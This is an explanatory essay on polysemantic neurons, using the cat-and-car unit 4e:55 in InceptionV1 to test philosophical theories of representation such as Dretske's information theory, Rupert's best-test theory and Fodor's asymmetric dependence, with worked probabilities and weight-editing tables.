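# The Disjunction Problem and Polysemantic Neurons

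## The cat-and-car neuron and the disjunction problem

The disjunction problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of mind about how an internal state comes to mean one thing and not another. If two kinds of thing, A and B, both cause the same state, a theory of meaning has to explain why the state means "A", and is mistaken when B causes it, rather than meaning "A or B" and being right both times. Philosophers raised the puzzle about thoughts, but a similar one arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and language models, because researchers who examine trained networks often find polysemantic neurons, which are single units that respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. The standard example responds to cats and to the fronts of cars. This raises the questions of whether the neuron represents "cat or car", represents cats and cars separately,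 or represents nothing, and whether it is ever wrong.

### The neuron

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by a weight that training has set, adds up the products together with a constant b, and puts out the total if the total is positive and zero if it is not:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A neuron "fires" when a is well above zero. Its output is a single number, and very different inputs can produce the same one. For example, a neuron might have a weight of 1 on a whisker detector, a weight of 1 on a radiator-grille detector, and b = 0. Whiskers at strength 5 with no grille give an output of 5, and so does a grille at strength 5 with no whiskers, so the output alone doesn't show which was present.

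The cat-and-car neuron, labeled 4e:55, is unit 55 of the mixed4e layer in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier that *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) introduced. Strictly speaking, it is a grid of neurons, since the network applies the same weights at every position in the image and gets one number for each position. It is clearest to ask what the number at one position represents when a cat or car is in the part of the image that affects it.

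Two published descriptions of the unit differ slightly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes it as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and the caption names cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, and omits foxes without comment. Both descriptions are based on images that a computer optimised to activate the unit and on photographs that activate it.

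*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Dreyer and colleagues found similar neurons in another image classifier, ResNet50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, and a third to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

Responding to more than one kind of case makes a neuron polysemantic only if the cases are unrelated. InceptionV1 also has neurons for dog heads that draw on two separate pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and Olah and colleagues treat these as perfectly good dog-head detectors. More recently, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition. It defines a neuron as polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and tampering with those activations changes the behaviour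 that goes with each concept. The descriptions of what excites 4e:55 are relevant only to the first of these conditions.

### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers would usually ask which "features" the neuron detects, but the word is ambiguous. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from the field's best-known papers. Olah and colleagues write that weights connect features, which implies that features are parts of the network, but they also write of "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog. Williams proposes using philosophers' existing distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The *vehicle* is the internal item that does the representing, such as the activation of one neuron, or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The *content* is what the vehicle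 represents, such as a cat, a curve or a patch of fur. On a map, for example, a blue line is the vehicle and the river it represents is the content.

The same usage persists. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activations, so for them it is a vehicle, though they identify it by the concept that goes with it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that the word "feature" covers two research questions: which contents a network has learned to represent, and which of its parts carry them.

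Neuron 4e:55 may be a vehicle whose content is difficult to specify. It may also be the wrong vehicle, in which case asking for its content is like asking what the third letter of a word refers to. A useful way to pin down a state's content is to give its correctness condition, which is how things must be for the state to be correct. A state with the content "cat" is correct if there is a cat there and incorrect if there is none.

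### The dog and the fox

Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) examines causal theories of representation, in particular those of Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske. Such theories start from the idea that a state represents whatever regularly causes it, but they have difficulty explaining how a state can misrepresent something.

Let R be an internal state and S the kind of situation it represents. If R is ever mistaken, then R sometimes occurs without S. Fodor calls such occurrences "wild". They have causes too, so let T be the kind of situation that causes them. R then occurs with S on some occasions and with T on others, so it correlates more reliably with "S or T" than with either alone. If reliable correlation fixes content, then the content of R is "S or T", and the occurrences caused by T are true, although they were supposed to be errors.

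Fodor states this argument abstractly, using letters, and later in the paper finds the same problem in tree rings caused by borers rather than by the passing years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, which traces the problem to Fodor, gives the usual illustration. Someone has a mental symbol that means "dog", and a fox, far off and in poor light, triggers it. We would naturally say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog, but on a causal theory the symbol might as well mean "dog or fox", in which case there was no mistake.

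The arithmetic favours the disjunction every time. If the symbol occurs a hundred times, ninety-seven times because of dogs and three times because of foxes at dusk, then "dog" fits 97 per cent of its occurrences and "dog or fox" fits all of them. In general

P(S or T | R) = P(S | R) + P(T | R) − P(S and T | R)

and this can never be smaller than P(S | R). Adding a disjunct never makes the fit worse, so a theorist who goes by fit alone will go on adding disjuncts until every cause of the state is part of its meaning and nothing counts as an error. Merely possible causes go in as well. Fodor argues that on Dretske's theory it is enough that T *would* have set off the state, even if T never came along.

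A theory that leaves no room for error is traditionally thought to fail as a theory of thought, because thoughts, unlike mere signs, can be false. Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, and if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire after all. Philosophers call this natural meaning. Beliefs and sentences, however, keep their meaning when they are false: "Colleen has measles" means the same thing when Colleen is well. Fodor makes the same point about correlation, which can be better or worse but cannot be *mistaken*. Outside the literature on thought, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes the possibility of misrepresentation one of its conditions on representation in computing systems, including neural networks.

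Error also helps explain behavior. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a person whose glasses flip the image that enters the eyes, and who reaches left for an object on the right. A natural explanation is that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. An account based only on information can't give this explanation, because the person's visual states carry just as much information about the object as anyone else's.

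Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" in a looser sense, in which the disjunction problem does not arise. According to Baker and colleagues, this sense covers any internal state that varies with the data. The cat-and-car neuron then represents cats, cars, whiskers, headlights and anything else it correlates with, so we can no longer claim that it stands for one of these and not the others. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, criticize researchers who draw large conclusions from this looser sense. They argue that measuring how a network's states vary with its inputs cannot, on its own, distinguish what a state represents from the cases in which it errs.

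### Where the neuron differs

In the dog-and-fox case, everyone knows the right answer before the theorising starts. Judging the fox to be a dog was a mistake, "dog or fox" is a philosopher's contrivance, and a theory that cannot exclude it as the content has failed. People are confident of this because foxes look like dogs, the light was bad, and the person would take the judgement back after a closer look.

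None of that applies to 4e:55. The neuron responds to cars in full daylight, so poor viewing conditions are not to blame. People do not confuse cars with cats, and the neuron does not later correct its response. There is also no obvious reason to treat "cat" as the meaning and cars as the mistake rather than the reverse, except perhaps that cats account for two of the three items on the 2020 list. Baker and colleagues discuss a case closer to Fodor's, in which an area of the human brain responds to faces and might respond in the same way to electrical outlets. Outlets resemble faces, and "face or outlet" sounds wrong as the meaning of the response. "Cat or car" does not sound wrong in the same way, and the disjunctive answer that causal theorists were trying to rule out is a serious candidate for this neuron.

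Reading the neuron as "cat or car" still leaves Fodor's problem. If foxes also excite the neuron, as the 2017 description states, someone who settles on that reading must still decide whether a fox is an error or a third disjunct.

### Three readings

Neither article describing the neuron is meant to establish its content, so the readings below come from applying Fodor's problem to the articles' findings. Here "cat" is short for cat faces and legs, and "car" for the fronts of cars.

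On the *disjunctive reading*, the neuron has one content, "cat or car". Its firing is correct if at least one of the two is in view, and incorrect otherwise.

On the *two-content reading*, the neuron carries "cat" and "car" as separate contents. "Cat" is correct only if there is a cat, and "car" only if there is a car.

On the *no-content reading*, the neuron's firing has no correctness condition, though something larger may have one. If the layer uses superposition, storing more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over many neurons, then "cat" belongs to a direction in the layer, and 4e:55 is one of the neurons that contribute to that direction.

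The table shows how each reading classifies four firings of the neuron. The raccoon case is hypothetical and assumes that a raccoon's face is enough like a cat's to make the neuron fire.

| What is there | Disjunctive reading | Two-content reading | No-content reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Correct | "Cat" correct, "car" incorrect | Neither correct nor incorrect |
| A car | Correct | "Cat" incorrect, "car" correct | Neither correct nor incorrect |
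| A raccoon | Incorrect | Both incorrect | Neither correct nor incorrect |
| A cat beside a car | Correct | Both correct | Neither correct nor incorrect |

The case of a lone cat separates the first two readings. If the neuron carries both contents every time it fires, then half of what it carries is false whenever it fires at an ordinary cat, which would be odd for a working part of a good classifier. A defender of two contents can reply that the neuron is ambiguous, like the word "bank". The surrounding sentence selects whether "bank" means a river's edge or a financial institution, and perhaps the rest of the layer similarly selects "cat" on some occasions and "car" on others. Firing at a lone cat is then correct as long as the layer selects "cat". But this reply relies on something outside the neuron to select the content, which brings it some way towards the view that the content belongs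 to the larger unit.

The neuron's response to a raccoon is incorrect on the first two readings, but not on the no-content reading. However, it is incorrect only if something keeps "raccoon" out of the list of disjuncts, or stops "cat" from widening to "cat or raccoon". Correlation can't do either, for the reason Fodor gave.

Researchers describe these neurons in different ways. Olah and colleagues write of neurons with "five different meanings", which suggests separate contents, while *Feature Visualization* takes examples like 4e:55 to suggest that neurons may not be the right semantic units. For the dog-head neurons, Olah and colleagues write of taking a union over cases, which is a disjunction, though one with a single familiar name.

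### A pattern common to both

All three readings assume that cats and cars have nothing relevant in common. Someone might object that the neuron represents a single visual pattern found on both, such as two bright round things on either side of a darker middle, which could be eyes or headlights. The content would then be about the image rather than animals or vehicles, and the neuron's firing would be correct for the cat, the car and the raccoon, as long as the pattern was present.

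*Feature Visualization* describes a precedent in an earlier layer of InceptionV1, a neuron that seemed at first to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. More varied images showed that it responds mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that excite it shows a spoon of similar texture and colour. Listing "dogs, spoons" would have misleadingly made the neuron look polysemantic. People may also have no word for the pattern a neuron responds to. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts with no natural human description, and a comment under the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines an investigator who finds that some quantity rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. The investigator calls it polysemantic, although both cases are increases in a single quantity, entropy.

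Olah and colleagues considered whether 4e:55 detects a single subtle property shared by cats and cars, and rejected the idea. The images they optimised to excite the neuron show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny fronts of cars, and they see no such property in them. That is a judgement from looking at pictures, and the same researchers admit that another family of neurons in the network, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, confused them at first and turned out to be simple. Still, the legs are hard to explain by a single property. A cat's face and a car might both have a pair of bright circles, but a furry leg does not, and any proposed property must cover all three.

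Every image that excites the neuron makes its weighted sum high, so the images always have at least that property in common. But if the neuron represented that property, it could never fire in error, so the proposal gives the same result as the endless disjunction. To be a real competitor, the common pattern needs a description that does not mention the neuron's own firing, so that the neuron could fire when the pattern was absent.

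## What the neuron responds to, and theories that read content from information

Whether 4e:55 detects one pattern common to cats and cars depends on what in an image makes it fire, which researchers can investigate in several ways. The results also matter to philosophical theories on which a state's content depends on how likely various things are when the state occurs, and how likely the state is when those things are present.

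### Finding what excites a neuron

One method is to make an image for the purpose. A program starts from random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's output, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. If x is the image, a(x) the neuron's output and η a small step size, each round replaces x as follows:

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

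Olah and colleagues value this method because it establishes a causal link. Everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more.

A program that climbs in this way stops at whichever peak it reaches. For a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, one run might produce a cat and another a blend of the two. *Feature Visualization* deals with this by optimising several images together, with a bonus for differing from one another. The bonus can also mislead, since it may add details that the neuron hardly responds to because the other images lack them.

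Researchers also run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that produce the neuron's highest outputs. This shows what the neuron responds to in practice, and Olah and colleagues use it to check for a second kind of stimulus. It is weaker evidence about causes, because if most of the top photographs show cats on sofas, the photographs alone don't show whether the cat or the sofa causes the high output. The top photographs can also omit a category altogether. Suppose cars usually produced outputs of about 10 and cats about 6. The twenty highest photographs might then all show cars, and the neuron would look monosemantic.

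The obvious precaution is to sample photographs from every level of the neuron's output. Olah and colleagues did this for curve detectors, neurons in an earlier layer that respond to curved edges. Moderate outputs generally came from imperfect curves or curves at slightly the wrong angle, which suggests a single kind of stimulus present to different degrees. But the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a rare second stimulus.

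The range of a neuron's outputs also affects what it could represent. So far "firing" has meant any output well above zero, but different levels might indicate different things, as they do in a thermometer. If cats always produced outputs between 5 and 7, and cars always produced outputs between 9 and 12, then outputs of 6 and 10 would be two states with different causes, and neither would need a disjunctive content. This version of the two-content reading would fail wherever the ranges overlapped, and some overlap seems likely, since a half-hidden car should produce a weaker response than one that fills the view. It would also be hard for a later neuron to respond to cats without responding more strongly to cars. It multiplies this output by one fixed weight, so an output of 10 for a car has a larger effect in the same direction than an output of 6 for a cat, unless inputs from other neurons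 cancel the difference.

### Testing for a shared property

Olah and colleagues use the optimised images to argue that the neuron does not respond to a property shared by cats and cars. The program that makes these images adds whatever raises the neuron's output, and it added whiskers. Cars have no whiskers, so if the neuron responded only to what cats and cars share, the program should not have added them. This argument is stronger than a report that they looked for a common feature and saw none.

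Someone could reply that "whiskers" is our description of some thin, pale lines, and that radiator grilles have thin, pale lines too. The optimised image shows which marks raise the output, but the same marks fit many descriptions. To choose between descriptions, we need images that fit one but not another. For example, AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, says that if the neuron detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should excite it too. The website reports that researchers have run experiments of this kind on similar neurons and found that only cats and cars excited them. However, it names no experiment, and the foxes in *Feature Visualization* conflict with the claim that only cats and cars excite such neurons. Each test also rules out just one candidate, so a neuron that does not respond to snakes might still detect pairs of bright circles.

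Artificial images would give a sharper test. For curve detectors, Olah and colleagues generated curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds, and for dog heads they suggest rendering images from a 3D model. A similar test for 4e:55 might use one image of two bright discs with a dark patch between them, with no cat or car, and another of a cat with its eyes shut. If the neuron fired at the cat but not at the discs, that would be strong evidence against the bright-circles proposal. On current evidence, a shared property that people would recognise is unlikely, but one that nobody has a word for is still possible.

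### Describing the responses

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) automates the step of putting what excites a neuron into words. Its program takes a list of labelled concepts and searches for the formula, built with AND, OR and NOT, that best matches the places where the neuron is active. It scores each formula by intersection over union, which is the area where the formula holds and the neuron is active, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. The search can return a formula such as "cat OR car". But the OR describes the neuron's responses, which are the same on all three readings from the previous section. The formula would be equally accurate whether the neuron had one disjunctive content, two contents or none.

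Searches of this kind also produce some matches by chance, and wider searches produce more. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that larger models have more possible spurious correlations between their activations and whatever property a researcher is investigating.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes a different problem, found in the language model BERT. The sentences that most excited a neuron in one dataset could suggest a simple meaning for it, while the top sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. The top examples therefore depend on the dataset as well as the neuron, so any theory that reads content from frequencies risks mistaking a feature of the dataset for the neuron's content.

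### Dretske's condition

To compare these theories, suppose that cats appear in 1 per cent of images and cars in 2 per cent, never together. The neuron fires for 90 per cent of the cat images, 80 per cent of the car images and 0.1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million images, it fires for 9,000 with cats, 16,000 with cars and 970 others, or 25,970 in all.

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) set a demanding standard. As Artiga and Sebastián explain in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a state R carries the information that S, given background conditions k, if

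P(S | R, k) = 1 and P(S | k) < 1

In other words, R makes S certain, and S was not certain already. A state that meets this condition for S also meets it for many vaguer claims that S entails. As Roche and Sober note in *Disjunction and Distality*, Dretske therefore added, roughly, that the content is the most specific claim for which the state meets the condition.

In the example, the neuron's firing doesn't make it certain that the image shows a cat, or a car, or even "cat or car", because the neuron also fires for 970 other images. Only a description broad enough to cover all of those images too is certain to be true, and under such a description the neuron is never wrong. Dretske's remedy was to apply the certainty condition only to a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that the symbol occurs only if the right thing is there. If anything else triggers the symbol afterwards, that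 is an error.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections from Fodor. The first is that there is no principled point at which a person stops learning. This has little force against InceptionV1, since engineers stop changing a network's weights at a definite moment. The second is that a fox would have triggered the learner's "dog" symbol if one had turned up just before the end of the lessons, so the learner might as well have learned "dog or fox". This objection applies even more strongly to the neuron, because InceptionV1 saw both cats and cars throughout its training, so the neuron's mixed response developed during the learning period itself. No teacher tried to tie 4e:55 to cats either, because the training labels apply to the network's final answer. Dretske's later work relies more on function, an idea already implicit in the learning period.

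### Two ways to measure the connection

Later theories compare probabilities instead of requiring certainty. We can measure how probable a cat is given that the neuron has fired, or how much more probable firing becomes given a cat, and the two measures give very different results. The table shows both for the example and adds a wider disjunction that includes birds, which appear in 5 per cent of the images and excite the neuron no more often than other irrelevant things do.

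| Candidate content | Probability of it, given firing | How many times likelier it makes firing |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.347 | 34.7 |
| Car | 0.616 | 30.8 |
| Cat or car | 0.963 | 32.1 |
| Cat, car or bird | 0.965 | 12.1 |

The probability given firing favours the disjunction over each disjunct, for the reason that Fodor gave, and it goes on to favour the disjunction with birds, although birds have nothing to do with the neuron. The other measure penalises the birds severely. It also cannot rank "cat or car" above both "cat" and "car". Writing F for firing, the probability of firing given the disjunction is

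P(F | cat or car) = [P(cat) P(F | cat) + P(car) P(F | car)] / [P(cat) + P(car)]

With the numbers from the example, this is (0.009 + 0.016) / 0.03, or about 0.83. The formula is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.8, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it. Dividing by the overall probability of firing, 0.02597, gives the figures in the last column and does not change their order. The argument depends on cats and cars appearing in separate images. If images containing both were common and rarely made the neuron fire, the disjunction could score higher than either disjunct.

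So a theorist who uses the second measure can exclude the disjunction, but the content is then "cat", and about 65 per cent of the neuron's firings count as mistakes. The choice of "cat" also depends on the small gap between 90 and 80 per cent. If the neuron had fired for 91 per cent of cars, its content would have been "car", and its firings for cats would have been the mistakes.

The second measure favours narrow contents, because some cats excite the neuron more reliably than others. If the neuron fires for 99 per cent of tabbies facing the camera, "tabby facing the camera" scores higher than "cat", by the same averaging argument that put "cat" above "cat or car". In a network that always gives the same output for the same image, the narrowing stops only at a set of images that all excite the neuron, where the probability of firing is 1. The first measure favours ever wider contents, so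 each measure needs some limit on the candidates.

The measures also differ in how they depend on the collection of images. If cats made up 3 per cent of the images and cars 1 per cent, the probability of a cat given firing would rise to 0.75 and that of a car would fall to 0.22, with no change in the network. The order of "cat" and "car" on the second measure would stay the same, because that order depends only on how the neuron responds to cats and to cars. This is a reason to prefer the second measure when researchers examine a neuron with one dataset and engineers use it on another.

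### Usher and Rupert

The psychologist Marius Usher uses both directions in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). On Usher's theory, as Artiga and Sebastián formulate it, a state R represents S if two inequalities hold:

P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other kind of thing S′

P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other representation R′

The first condition compares different things as causes of the same state, and the second compares different states as signs of the same thing. Usher was writing about concepts in the mind, but the conditions are easy to apply to the neuron. "Cat" passes the first, because cats excite the neuron more reliably than cars do. Whether it passes the second depends on the rest of the network. When 4e:55 fires, the probability of a cat is only 0.35. If some other neuron fires almost exclusively at cats, it is a better sign of a cat, and "cat" fails. "Car"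 and "cat or car" have already failed, so in that case the theory gives 4e:55 no content. This agrees with the no-content reading, though for a different reason.

That result may reflect the second inequality more than the neuron. Artiga and Sebastián object that the inequality prevents two states from having the same content. When a person sees and hears the path of a moving object, the visual and auditory states both seem to represent the path, but the theory allows only the state that is the better sign of the path to represent it. Likewise, if a network had ten neurons for cats, nine would represent something else or nothing.

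Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, adds that mistakes are a normal product of noisy processing in the brain and need not involve any malfunction. Noise can't explain how 4e:55 could be mistaken about cars, because the neuron fires at the same photograph of a car every time. Usher also holds that present behaviour matters more than history, and uses an experiment by Freedman and colleagues as an example. They found cells in monkeys' brains that responded to cats after long training with cats and dogs, and then to long-legged animals after the task changed. On Usher's view, the cells now represent long-legged animals. By the same reasoning, InceptionV1's training affects the content of 4e:55 only by shaping how the neuron now responds.

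Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, uses only the probability of the state given the thing. The theory covers basic mental terms for natural kinds, such as an infant's earliest concepts. A kind's success rate for a term is the number of times its members have caused that term, divided by the number of times they have caused any term. The term refers to the kind with the highest rate, even if other things trigger it more often in total. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, one kind has triggered a term in four encounters out of six and another in three out of three, so the term refers to the second kind.

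Rupert avoids the slide towards narrow contents by admitting only natural kinds as candidates, which rules out both "tabby facing the camera" and "horse, or cow on a dark night". Rupert argues that a theory that explains reference in terms of the sciences should use the kinds those sciences recognise. This limits the candidates in a principled way, but it fits the neuron badly because cars are artefacts. If cars are not candidates, 4e:55 represents cats by default, and its 16,000 firings at cars count as mistakes only because the theory excludes artefacts.

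Rupert's theory, unusually, allows a term to be "truly disjunctive" when two or more kinds have roughly equal success rates, no other kind scores substantially higher, and there is a large gap below them. Rupert mentions jade, a name that covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. In the example, cats score 0.9, cars 0.8, and everything else about 0.001, so if we let cars in, 4e:55 appears to qualify and would mean "cat or car".

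It is unclear how close two success rates must be to count as "roughly equal". Elsewhere Rupert suggests using statistical significance to decide whether one kind's success rate is higher than another's. With 10,000 cats and 20,000 cars, the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 is far too large to be due to chance, so by that standard the neuron means "cat". But significance depends on sample size, and a neuron's content should not change from "cat or car" to "cat" because someone has tested more photographs. A fixed margin would be better, though it is hard to say what would make one margin correct.

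### A measure that favours "cat or car"

Neither measure in the table strikes a balance between missing cats and cars and letting in irrelevant things. Roche and Sober point out that Fodor and Dretske use "correlation" for a single conditional probability, whereas in statistics it usually means a coefficient that takes account of how common both things are. For a candidate X and a state F, this coefficient is

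r(X, F) = [P(X and F) − P(X) P(F)] / √[P(X) P(not X) P(F) P(not F)]

It is 0 if X and F are independent and 1 if they always occur together. In the example, it is 0.55 for "cat", 0.70 for "car", 0.89 for "cat or car" and 0.53 once birds are included. The score that Mu and Andreas use, computed over whole images, gives the same order, with values of 0.33, 0.53, 0.81 and 0.31.

Correlation in this sense does not favour every disjunction. Suppose that dogs appear 2 per cent of the time and cause a "dog" symbol in 90 per cent of cases, that foxes appear 1 per cent of the time and cause it in 5 per cent, and that nothing else ever causes it. The coefficient is then 0.93 for "dog" and 0.78 for "dog or fox". On this measure, the fox is a mistake because most foxes do not cause the symbol, whereas the car is part of the neuron's content because most cars excite the neuron. This is the best statistical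 argument for the disjunctive reading, and it allows for error, since a firing at a bird or a raccoon would be incorrect.

### The pattern and the cat

Unfortunately, the coefficient has trouble with the steps between a cat and the neuron. A cat in front of a camera produces a pattern of pixels, and the pattern produces the firing. If the cat affects the neuron only through the pattern, then the coefficients multiply:

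r(cat, F) = r(cat, pattern) × r(pattern, F)

If the cat's correlation with the pattern and the pattern's correlation with firing are both 0.9, the cat's correlation with firing is 0.81. The pattern has the higher correlation with firing whenever its connection with cats is imperfect. The same goes for cats and cars together, since the neuron receives only pixels from either. The weighted sum that the neuron computes from the previous layer has the highest correlation of all, because it determines whether the neuron fires. Philosophers call this the distality problem. A theory of content should allow some states to be about things out in the world, even though events nearer to those states are better correlated with them.

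To see how widespread the problem is, Roche and Sober tested eight theories that use only causes and probabilities, including versions of the two measures in the table, and 240 combinations of them. Their tests are lenient. A theory passes the disjunction test if it selects X over "X or Y" on at least one possible assignment of probabilities, and the distality test is similar. A theory that chooses the candidate with the highest probability given the state passes the distality test, because a cat can look many different ways and each single pattern may be less probable than a cat, but it always fails the disjunction test. A theory that chooses the candidate that makes the state most probable passes the disjunction test but always fails the distality test. None of the eight theories or their combinations passes both tests, and neither does a theory based on the correlation coefficient.

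Roche and Sober did find one theory that passes. It selects the candidate with the largest value of P(X | R)² − P(X)², though they call the formula strange-looking and do not defend it. But it fails if the disjunction test requires that X and Y each make the state more probable. Cats and cars each make 4e:55 more likely to fire, so the theory does not help with this neuron. Roche and Sober allow that a theory could still combine probabilities with something else. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, offers another causal theory, built on information theory, as a solution to misrepresentation and disjunction. Such a theory would also have to deal with distality to avoid Roche and Sober's objection.

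An information-based theory could also restrict which causes count. Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, identifies a state's referent with the set of causes on which the state depends most strongly across all conditions, excluding anything inside the system's own computation. For 4e:55, this rules out the earlier layers but not the pixels, which reach the network from outside, so the theory would probably still assign the neuron the content "a certain arrangement of light and dark" rather than "cat or car". Artiga and Sebastián make a similar complaint about brains, since patterns of light are outside the head too. They also doubt that we can say what counts as part of the computation without first deciding which states are representations.

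A person's thought about a dog is plainly about the dog, not the person's retina. It is less obvious that a pattern of pixels is the wrong content for a neuron in an image classifier, because the classifier receives only images. But even if the content of 4e:55 is a pattern of pixels, it is still disjunctive unless cats and cars have some pattern in common, so choosing a proximal content does not solve the disjunction problem.

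### Bees and drone flies

All these theories rank candidate contents, and a ranking usually has a winner. They would assign a content even to a neuron with random weights, because it would respond to some things more than others. Artiga and Sebastián object that the theories therefore don't explain why a state represents anything at all. Every effect carries information about its causes, but few effects are representations. On the no-content reading, 4e:55 is not one of those few, and we can't rule that out from the probabilities in the example.

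They also describe a case that bears directly on the disjunctive reading. Drone flies are harmless, but predators avoid them because they look like honeybees. Suppose that bees and drone flies each trigger a predator's brain state 60 per cent of the time, and that drone flies are more common. Rupert's clause about equal success rates would make the content "bee or drone fly", and the predator would be right to avoid both. But it seems much more natural to say that the state means "bee", or perhaps "dangerous insect", and that the flies fool the predator. Otherwise it is hard to explain why the predator passes up a harmless meal.

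Artiga and Sebastián consider the reply that the predator's state represents drone flies after all. They think Rupert leans towards this kind of reply in a similar case, where a female's state for choosing mates correlates better with males of another species and so might represent those males. They reject the reply because it would leave the animals' behaviour unexplained. Someone who shares their view of the predator should be cautious about reading "cat or car" from the neuron's success rates, because the statistics have the same form in both cases: two kinds of thing trigger one state at similar rates, and little else does. If "bee" is right for the predator, it is right because of what the predator does when the state occurs and why it has such a state. Even a complete list of what excites 4e:55 would not include either kind of fact about the neuron.

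## Asymmetric dependence tested by cutting connections

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem depends on which causes of a state would still trigger it if others stopped doing so, not on how often each one does. Two kinds of thing might trigger a state equally often, as the bees and drone flies do, yet one might trigger it only because the other does. Fodor proposed in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that this difference fixes what a mental symbol means, and he refined the proposal in *A Theory of Content* (1990). The proposal is hard to test on a person's thoughts, but in an artificial network a researcher can change a weight and see which responses remain.

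### Fodor's conditions

Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, sets out the 1990 version. A symbol "X" means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. Xs have actually caused some "X"s.
3. If anything other than X causes "X"s, it does so only because Xs cause "X"s, and not the other way round.
4. Things other than Xs have actually caused some "X"s.

The third condition, asymmetric dependence, is the most important. Foxes trigger a person's "dog" symbol because they look like dogs. If dogs stopped triggering the symbol, foxes would stop too. But if the person learned to tell the two apart, foxes would stop triggering it and dogs would not. The fox connection therefore depends on the dog connection, but not vice versa, so the symbol means "dog" and the person is mistaken when a fox triggers it.

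The same reasoning is supposed to exclude "dog or fox". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a law that dogs or foxes cause the symbol would fail if dogs stopped causing it, since foxes cause it only because they resemble dogs. But the law about dogs could hold without the law about dogs or foxes, because dogs alone might cause the symbol.

Fodor's condition requires that one connection depend on another now, not just that it arose from it. Otherwise Pavlov's dogs would be a counterexample. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation is not a thought about food. If the connection between food and salivation broke now, a well-trained dog might still salivate at the bell for a while. For a neuron, the order in which it learned its responses therefore doesn't matter. Even if 4e:55 responded to cats before it responded to cars, it meets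 the condition only if its response to cars now depends on its response to cats.

Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, restates the condition in terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have been. Some world in which only dogs trigger the symbol must be more like ours than any world in which something else triggers it and dogs do not. Fodor distrusted such translations but sometimes used them, as in his reply to an objection from Ned Block, which Mariano describes. Block's objection was that the string of letters "cow" could have meant "tree", and then trees would have triggered it while cows did not, so the effect of trees does not seem to depend on the effect of cows. Fodor replied that getting to such a world takes two changes, breaking the connection with cows and setting up a new one with trees. If we make only the first and keep everything else equal, nothing triggers the symbol.

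### Cutting the weights

Fodor wrote about mental symbols, but we can apply his conditions to a neuron by treating its firing as the symbol. Suppose the neuron has two inputs, one from a cat-face detector and one from a car-front detector, each with a weight of 1, and that its constant b is 0.

The cat-face detector outputs 5 for a cat and 4 for a raccoon, which looks somewhat like a cat. The car-front detector outputs 5 for a car. The table shows the neuron's output for each animal or vehicle after various edits.

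| Edit | Cat | Car | Raccoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Set the cat weight to 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Set the car weight to 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Make the cat-face detector ignore raccoons | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Make the cat-face detector ignore cats but not raccoons | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Lower b to −4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the neuron to mean "cat", cars would have to stop activating it once cats no longer did. But setting the cat weight to zero leaves the response to cars unchanged. Cutting the car weight likewise has no effect on the response to cats. Neither response depends on the other, so neither "cat" nor "car" meets the conditions.

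Fodor's answer to Block does not help here, because trees in Block's example needed a new connection, whereas cars already have one. A single edit to the original network produces one in which cars still excite the neuron but cats do not.

The fox and the car differ because foxes trigger the "dog" symbol by looking like dogs, whereas cars do not excite the neuron by looking like cats. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, reports a related complaint from Aytekin and Sayan. Horses cause thoughts of cows because the two animals look alike, but milk also causes thoughts of cows and looks nothing like one. They argue that when two causes share no properties, breaking one connection need not break the other. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, also argue that Fodor does not give conditions that are sufficient for content without appealing to meaning.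 "Robustness" is Fodor's word for the fact that a symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes it. The cat-and-car neuron has varied causes without asymmetry, but whether it also has a single meaning is in dispute.

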